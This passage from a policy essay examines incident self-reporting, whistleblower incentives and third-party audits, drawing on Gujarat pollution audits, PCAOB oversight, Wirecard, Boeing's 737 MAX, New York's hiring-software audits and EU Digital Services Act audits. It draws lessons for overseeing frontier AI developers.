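His remedies are lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $1,000 fee would raise the bank's reporting threshold from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 950. A fee would be a bad idea for self-reports, which already hurt the reporter too much. For AI incidents, it would be better to define the trigger narrowly and require enough detail that filing takes real effort.

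Banks over-report partly because their reports are about customers, so they rarely embarrass the bank. An AI company reports on itself, but disclosing minor incidents would do it almost as little harm. If a law is vague about what must be reported and carries a large fine, a developer might therefore report hundreds of trivial incidents to protect itself and still conceal the one that would bring lawsuits.

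### Candour or accountability

Immunity from punishment can lead people to report much more. In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, promised them confidentiality, and protected them from punishment except for serious misconduct such as gross negligence. Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Immunity can't explain the whole increase, because reporting was also newly compulsory.

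But a promise not to punish can let a company escape responsibility for harm it could have prevented. A developer that expected immunity for anything it reported might release a model too early and report the problems afterwards. Victims would reasonably object if the report protected the developer from punishment.

Liability for damages gives companies a strong reason to prevent harm, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep incriminating facts out of writing. Plaintiffs can quote a company's own disclosures against it, as those suing OpenAI have done. A company that expects this may write a shorter report or avoid an internal investigation.

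American cartel policy is a useful compromise. Since 1993 the Justice Department has given full immunity from criminal prosecution to the first company that confesses to an illegal price-fixing agreement before an investigation begins, if it meets certain conditions. The others can still face charges. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, probably because each cartel member now had to worry that another would confess first. Customers can still sue the company that confessed for compensation. This competition to confess would be hard to reproduce in AI, though, because a developer that hides a failed safety test usually has no partner in the offence.

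Another solution is to have one body learn from failures and another punish them. NASA and the FAA divide the work this way for near misses. For crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can still use much of the factual evidence its investigators collect, so an airline can't hide a fact by telling the board about it.

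That distinction would suit frontier AI. A law could bar a regulator from fining a company on the basis of its own incident report, but let the regulator punish the same conduct if it found separate evidence. The regulator would need its own inspectors and the power to demand documents, because without them a company that reported its conduct would in effect be immune from punishment for it.

A separate learning body also has less power to get problems fixed. The Transportation Department must respond to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, but it can reject them. The learning body should not keep everything confidential. If a developer reported that it had lost control of a model, officials would have to act immediately, even if that discouraged other developers from reporting.

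### Employees who contradict the report

Whistleblowers make concealment riskier because they raise the chance of detection. Suppose 30 employees know about a failure and each has a 2 per cent chance of telling the regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tells is about 45 per cent. In the earlier example, with the concealment penalty and the reputational cost included, that would make the company report even if it had to pay a penalty of more than $4 million. Real employees influence one another, so the true figure could be much lower in a company where everyone is afraid or loyal.

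Employees expose a significant share of corporate wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent of the cases, auditors 10 per cent and the US Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent. The sample covers only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

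Many employees had good reason to keep quiet. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said that they had been fired, resigned under pressure or seen their job change significantly. Legal protection from retaliation has often fallen short. Congress protected employees of listed companies in 2002, but the legal scholar Richard Moberly found that only 3.6 per cent of those who brought complaints in the first three years won at the initial stage. Some of the complaints were surely weak, but an employee who saw those odds would hardly feel protected.

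Rewards seem to make more difference. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money recovered. The act often applies in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent elsewhere. The gap is large, though some of it may be due to other differences between healthcare and the rest of the economy.

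Evidence also suggests that rewards prevent fraud. Since 2010 the SEC has had to pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies that the programme affected strongly with companies whose employees could already claim rewards under state laws. They estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent. This estimate is more useful than a count of tips, because a programme that prevents fraud might eventually receive fewer tips.

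Rewards can also attract too many reports. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The SEC can manage this volume because it pays only for information that leads to a penalty, so sending thousands of weak tips earns nothing.

Whistleblowers could be especially valuable at AI companies, since few outsiders can see a failed safety test or an unreleased model. Several AI laws now protect employees who speak up. But protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone whose wealth is mostly in the company's shares. OpenAI's former employees, for example, risked losing their shares for criticising the company. Rewards on the SEC's model would depend on large fines. If the maximum fine were $1 million, a 30 per cent share would be $300,000, probably too little to persuade a senior AI researcher to risk a career.

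## What makes an outside audit reliable?

Employees who fear for their careers may never contradict their company's report, so some laws also require an outside audit. But the audited organisation usually chooses and pays the auditor and can hire someone else next time, so an auditor who writes a damaging report risks losing a client. Financial audits work this way in most countries, as do the first compulsory audits of hiring software and online platforms.

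Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for ten years. An honest but damaging report could cost the firm $1 million in future profit. If a false report has a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty has to be about $20 million for the expected loss to be as large. Selling other services to the same client gives the firm more to lose. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other services. Auditors may also be biased without intending to be. The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

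A reputation for honesty is also worth money to an auditor, because investors trust accounts more when a respected firm has approved them. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, lost its reputation after Enron's fraud came out, and collapsed in 2002. But a company that buys an audit only because the law requires one may prefer a lenient auditor, in which case a firm loses business by being known as strict.

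### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could bar auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when the full set of samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

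In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the board's cooperation. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new system. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit, whatever the readings showed. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and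 the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for soot and dust in chimney gas, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Some 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Auditors reported readings just under the limit even for some plants that were much cleaner, probably because inventing a figure was cheaper than measuring one.

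Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false passes by about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Firms that did so reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors. The improvement was incomplete, since the assigned auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit for soot and dust.

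About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

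Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, because the board was unlikely to penalise the others heavily even if an audit accurately reported their pollution. When its own inspectors found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it started at every plant in the new system at the same time, so the experiment didn't test it separately. The parts probably depend on one another. A flat fee does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and without repeat measurements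 an assigned auditor could take both the fee and a bribe. A government that copied only one part might not get the same result.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package costs about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spend on cutting pollution, and brings benefits of about $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the measurements might start to collude with the auditors. About three in ten plants also filed no audit in a given year, under either system. Among plants that hired their own auditors, those that didn't file seemed to include some especially dirty ones.

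### Twice as many inspections

The same team also tested whether the board could reduce pollution by inspecting plants more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate for a random group of plants raised compliance only slightly. According to an earlier version of the paper, these plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the limits, but the board was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, which emitted at least five times the permitted amount.

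The board already had some idea which plants polluted most. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. The extra random inspections mostly found violations too small to bring a serious penalty. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. That estimate comes from a model of how the board and the plants behave, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

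More information therefore doesn't reduce pollution much if the regulator ignores most of it. The two experiments also suggest that assigning auditors at random stops plants from choosing friendly ones, but that inspecting plants at random wastes visits on those a good inspector would skip. However, officials who can choose which plants to inspect could also skip those run by their friends.

### Who inspects the auditors?

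American law deals with the auditor's conflict of interest differently, through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors has to choose them, and auditors cannot sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest firms that audit listed companies every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits to see whether it had enough evidence for its opinions, and the PCAOB must publish a report on every inspection.

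Public inspections of auditors seem to have made company accounts more credible. The inspections took effect for different companies at different times, depending on the company's auditor and the end of its financial year. Chicago Booth's *2015-16 IGM Year in Review* describes how Christian Leuz, Mark Maffett and Brandon Gipper used these differences to compare companies already covered with companies that were not. They found that investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once public oversight of its auditor began.

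Investors could be wrong to trust the accounts more, so it also helps to look at how auditors behave. Some countries, including China, long refused to let PCAOB inspectors visit local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that allow inspections may differ in other ways, but both studies suggest that inspections help.

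Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and the firm revised some of its paperwork before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The repeat measurements in Gujarat were harder to prepare for, because teams from the colleges arrived unannounced and measured the pollution itself instead of reading the auditor's file.

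The PCAOB's inspection results have recently become harder to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that 26 per cent of the audits inspected at the four largest firms in 2023 had serious gaps in their evidence. The figure fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. At EY it fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent in two years. The article questions whether audits improved so quickly. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private before publication.

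The author admits his explanation is speculative. The firms had been improving for several years, and on the earlier trend the 2025 figure would have been about 17 per cent. But the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether audits got better or inspection became more lenient. An annual count of problems is a poor measure of safety if the people counting them are under pressure to find fewer.

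### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for every year from 2014 to 2018.

Wirecard claimed that a trustee held much of this money for it at a bank in Singapore. The obvious check was to ask the bank, but from 2016 to 2018 EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. The Irish Times (2023) reported that a former Wirecard manager later told a Munich court he had forged bank statements and balance confirmations in the trustee's name.

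On 16 March 2017, Wirecard's auditor, EY, warned the company in writing that it had not properly proved some of its revenue for 2015 and 2016. On 29 March, EY threatened to qualify its opinion, which means it would publicly state its reservations. A week later it approved the accounts without stating any reservations, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. EY may have received evidence that week that satisfied it, but investors saw only the clean opinion and not the earlier warnings. A rule that auditors must send such warnings to a regulator would have given the regulator the chance to ask what had changed.

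That would have helped only if the regulator was willing to listen. In 2019 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned investors from making new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against Financial Times journalists who had reported suspicions about the company.

An auditor can read every document it asks for and still be misled if the audited company controls where the documents come from, as happened at Wirecard. AI audits could fail in the same way if the developer runs all the safety tests and gives the auditor only the results.

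### Factory inspections for famous brands

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Some of these audits have missed fatal dangers. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, about three weeks after the factory received an international certificate for good working conditions.

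*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined what makes supplier audits stricter, using nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when they had less training or experience, when the team was all male, and when someone on the team had audited the same factory before. All-male teams may have recorded fewer because many factory workers are women, who may speak more freely to a female auditor.

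This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat evidence because nobody went back to the factories to count the violations that auditors had missed. Buyers may pay for audits mainly at suppliers they already distrust. A factory may also have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed some after the first. But the finding about who pays matches the Gujarat result, and the findings on training and team composition suggest that an auditor without a conflict of interest can still miss many violations. Changing team members between visits is an easy precaution.

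### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. At Boeing, these employees acted for the government, but the company paid them and managed their careers.

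Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had known of the danger for years. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

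Boeing's authorised employees may have had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Delegation wasn't the only cause. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed, and a company can deceive even a regulator that does all its own checks. The FAA had also delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. Delegation is most dangerous for a new and poorly understood system such as MCAS, because regulators' engineers who never examine the system may not know what to ask.

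In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act for it and allowed penalties for managers who interfere with them. The FAA had also stopped Boeing from giving final approval to each finished 737 MAX. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume some of these approvals, but only in alternate weeks, with government inspectors handling them in the other weeks. This arrangement requires fewer government staff while keeping the inspectors familiar with the work.

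### Which safeguards have the best evidence?

The best-supported design combines independent selection, independent payment and repeat checks. The evidence comes from a randomised experiment that measured both the auditors' honesty and the pollution, but only in one heavily industrial part of India. Other sectors would need to adapt the design. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex cases, because a financial auditor may need months to understand a bank, whereas measuring a chimney takes a day. Auditing a frontier developer is probably more like auditing a bank. The PCAOB studies also support repeat checks, which seem to work best when auditors can't predict which work will be checked.

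The case for giving auditors access rests on individual failures. EY could have asked the Singapore bank about Wirecard's money but didn't. At Boeing, important test results never reached the FAA. Auditors need a right to collect their own evidence, including from third parties, and a duty to use that right. No experiment shows how much difference this would make, but an auditor who sees only what the company provides can do little to detect a forged document.

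It is less clear that penalizing auditors for bad work improves their work. Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) fined Wirecard's auditor €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on listed companies or other businesses of public interest as new audit clients. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. Another seven gave up their licences, which ended the cases against them. In the example of the $100,000 client, a €500,000 fine would not make honesty the more profitable choice even if exposure were certain.

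Damages could be much larger, but winning them is slow and uncertain. At the time of the audits, German law capped a negligent auditor's liability to a listed client at €4 million. A 2021 reform raised the cap to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. Wirecard's insolvency administrator wants €1.5 billion from EY, and in December 2025 Germany's highest civil court gave him access to most of the EY files he had asked for. finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026) explains that in October 2026 the same court kept investors' claims against EY out of a joint test case about false information to the market, though investors can still sue individually. According to the claimants' lawyers in Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), the court also indicated that EY would be liable to investors only for intentional and immoral harm. More than six years after the collapse,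 those lawyers were still preparing to restart their suspended lawsuits.

The two Gujarat experiments provide strong evidence that a regulator has to act on what auditors find. Around the time of the first, local industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow up on them. The court refused, but the complaint was largely accurate. Officials thought the reports too unreliable to use, so they reviewed them mostly as a formality, which gave auditors even less reason to measure anything.

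## What have the first compulsory algorithm audits produced?

Auditors in Gujarat had legal pollution limits to check against, but the first laws to require audits of algorithms set less definite standards. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish a measure of bias for their hiring software but sets no limit on that measure. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to control broad risks, such as illegal content and harm to children, but there is no agreed way to measure whether they succeed.

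### Hiring software in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

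The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If a company gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight in a hiring decision and an interview 60 per cent, the law doesn't cover the tool, but it would if the company swapped the weights. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool and don't have to report that decision to the city. Applicants cannot see the weights.

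The audit has to report impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. An impact ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30 and 24 per cent, and the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80. For tools that only give scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. Since 1978, American regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to fix or stop using a tool with a ratio below 0.8.

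The ratio also depends on whose data the auditor uses. In some circumstances, an employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool. Suppose the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women at one company, for a ratio of 0.60. At the other companies, it selects 540 of 1,800 men and 486 of 1,800 women. The pooled ratio is 0.87, and the first company could post that figure.

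*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also allow an audit to exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses the choice. The rules largely let the auditor decide how to examine the tool and what evidence to collect. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability among the main difficulties they met when analysing audits under the law. They sell audit software, so they have an interest in stricter rules, but the pooled example shows why the source of the data matters.

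### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues asked 155 student investigators to check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. The students could also have missed documents, although audits that are so hard to find are of little use to applicants. Employers have so much discretion that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit was legally required, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

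The high ratios are just as hard to interpret. The audited tools may treat groups fairly, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. A low published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, so an employer that expects a low ratio has good reason to read the definition narrowly.

The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day that an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. A year of daily use could therefore cost up to $546,500. But if the chance of detection is 1 per cent, the expected fine is about $5,500, which gives an employer little reason to pay for an audit and risk publishing a bad result.

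The chance of detection seems to have been very low. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to a December 2025 audit of the department by New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli. His staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters never reached the department. A better helpline would have solved only part of the problem, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them (comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

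The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may not be actual violations, since an outside reviewer has the same difficulty as the students. Even so, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective".

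*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. Better handling of complaints and more careful reviews should catch employers that openly use a covered tool without posting an audit, but they will do much less about employers that have quietly decided their tools aren't covered. To check those decisions, the city would need to know which software each employer uses and how much weight it carries in hiring decisions. The city could get this information by requiring employers to register their hiring tools, including those they consider exempt, and to explain each exemption.

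### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The European Commission enforces the DSA's strictest rules and decides which services they cover. It designates services that about 10 per cent of the EU's population use each month. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in the EU's General Court, lost, and have appealed (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so a frontier developer's best-known product now comes under the same rules.

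Each designated service must assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" it creates, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. It must also choose and pay an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the DSA. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the auditor must recommend improvements unless the opinion is "positive". The service then has a month to write an implementation report, in which it either adopts each recommendation or explains why it won't and what it will do instead. It later publishes the risk assessment, the audit and the implementation report. The maximum fine for breaking the DSA is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

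At face value, the audits have been harsh. In the first round, published in late 2024, every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. A year later, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one.

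But one failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one minor failure gets the same label as a platform with dozens. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) reports milder results, with only 11 per cent of opinions negative in the first round and 6 per cent in the second, while the positive share rose from 72 to 79 per cent. Some auditors also grade the failures. The 2025 audit of Google's app store (Google, 2025) separates partial compliance, labelled "negative – except for", from outright non-compliance.

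KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but it is one of the main auditors. Its figures also have no category for obligations on which an auditor declined to give an opinion, since the three shares add up to 100 per cent each year. If auditors stop judging the most disputed obligations, the negative share can fall without any platform changing what it does.

### Passing the paperwork

The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks are the most relevant to AI, because they resemble what a safety framework is supposed to do. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), John Albert, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, examined how all 19 first-round audits covered these duties. He found that the auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. Most platforms passed, sometimes with comments.

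Platforms must do an extra risk assessment before they launch a feature likely to have a "critical" effect on risk. In at least three audits, including those of Booking.com and Google Search, the auditor recommended a clearer policy on when to do one but did not say whether the platform should already have done one for a particular feature. That judgment would have required a definition of "critical", and no official one existed. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some reports relied on compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves.

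Auditors have struggled with narrower duties too. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined first-round audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on matters such as how much control users have over recommendations, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on whether influencers can label paid posts. Auditors judged all eight compliant but disagreed on what the duty required. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) studied how 19 first-round audits checked the platforms' transparency data and also found serious problems with verification.

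The risk assessments haven't clearly improved under this scrutiny. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, written with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compared the first two published sets and found no meaningful change in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. Comparison became harder in 2026. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one document with 45 per cent fewer pages and changed how it ranks risks, and several other companies also changed their scoring.

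### X changes its auditor

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled systemic risk, because the Commission was already investigating them. The auditors followed guidance from an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, the three firms that did 17 of the 19 audits. They argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert thinks they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. He cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the DSA lets auditors withhold an opinion in such cases.

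The auditors' argument is weak, because an audit opinion is a judgement on the evidence the auditor collected, and an auditor can say so in the report. FTI Consulting, which is outside the industry group, gave opinions on the social network X while X was under investigation. Two of FTI's conclusions on systemic risk were negative. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but never provided it.

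X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It said that the Commission was still investigating, that the rules were unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round X hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. The critical audit therefore had little consequence for X, and auditors could conclude that criticizing a client risks losing it.

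A company that changes auditors doesn't always get a more lenient one. AliExpress also left its first auditor, KPMG, and by 2026 was using FTI. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", but FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. Other audits in the third round still had gaps. According to Scott and Jahangir, KPMG gave no opinion on some of TikTok's duties, including the protection of minors, and Deloitte left seven areas out of its audit of the clothing retailer Shein.

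### What the fines were based on

By early December 2026, the Commission had fined three companies and reached 20 preliminary findings that a platform had broken the DSA, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The table shows the main evidence in each case and what the company's audit could have contributed.

| Company and fine | Its own reports and answers | Commission's inquiry | Outside groups | Published audit |
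|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025, €120m | Answers to information requests | Tests of its advertising archive | Study of missing advertisements | Came out after the preliminary findings |
| Temu, May 2026, €200m | Risk assessments and answers | Test purchases, customs data | Consumer groups' complaints and tests | None by December 2025 |
| AliExpress, July 2026, €550m | Risk assessments and answers | Tests of its marketplace | Information from third parties | First auditor gave no opinion on these duties |

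The fine on X was for a misleading "verified" badge, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The Commission did not publish the decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives did. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how officials tried the advertising archive themselves and found that users had to wait three minutes and 20 seconds even for an empty report. A French research institute had shown that the archive held only 58 per cent of the advertisements that a sample of users had seen. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) also stresses the role of evidence from civil society groups. The Commission had announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audits came out, so an audit could hardly have started the case. The fine also did not cover the systemic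 risk duties that FTI had criticised.

The case against Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, began with complaints filed in May 2024 by BEUC, which represents consumer groups across Europe. BEUC later published tests that found toys with up to 240 times the legal limit of some harmful chemicals (Jahangir, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, 2026). The European Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. The Commission then compared these results with Temu's risk assessment. Its main criticism was that the assessment relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal goods (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

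The Commission used the same approach against AliExpress. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) reports that the company overestimated its detection systems and relied on a single, inadequate measure of how well its moderation worked. Counterfeits and unsafe toys stayed on sale for weeks after AliExpress detected them. The company reportedly plans to appeal, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026).

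Officials may still have used the audits. The Commission's lists of evidence for Temu and AliExpress aren't exhaustive, and investigators could take questions from an audit without citing it in a decision. But the Commission imposed all three fines without relying on an auditor's conclusion. The DSA's self-reports have been much more useful to the Commission than the audits, because the law penalises companies for careless risk assessments and the Commission could test the products itself.

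Meta's case might lead other companies to admit fewer risks in their assessments. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had named this risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, and the Commission cited those reports as a sign that the company had not learned from experience, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Meta rejects the finding and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025. But leaving risks out of an assessment can also lead to a fine, as Temu was fined for understating its risks.

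Enforcement is slow, however. The three fines came 19 to 28 months after the Commission opened its investigations. Temu could fairly say that its fine concerned a 2024 assessment, not its current systems. Some cases end without a fine. For example, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta to make its complaints systems easier to use. Such commitments may help users sooner than a long court case would.

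A yearly audit could reveal problems faster than this, but only if someone had to respond to it. FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. Pornhub still refuses to check ages across its site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that reasoning but cannot overrule the company. The DSA lets a platform reject a recommendation if it gives reasons, and sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether those reasons are good enough.

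## What must frontier AI developers report, and to whom?

Platforms covered by the DSA write their own risk assessments, but the European Commission can fine them for careless ones. The laws for frontier developers also start from a company's own account of its risks. The frontier laws differ from one another in how much of that account the public sees and in what officials can do with the unpublished parts.

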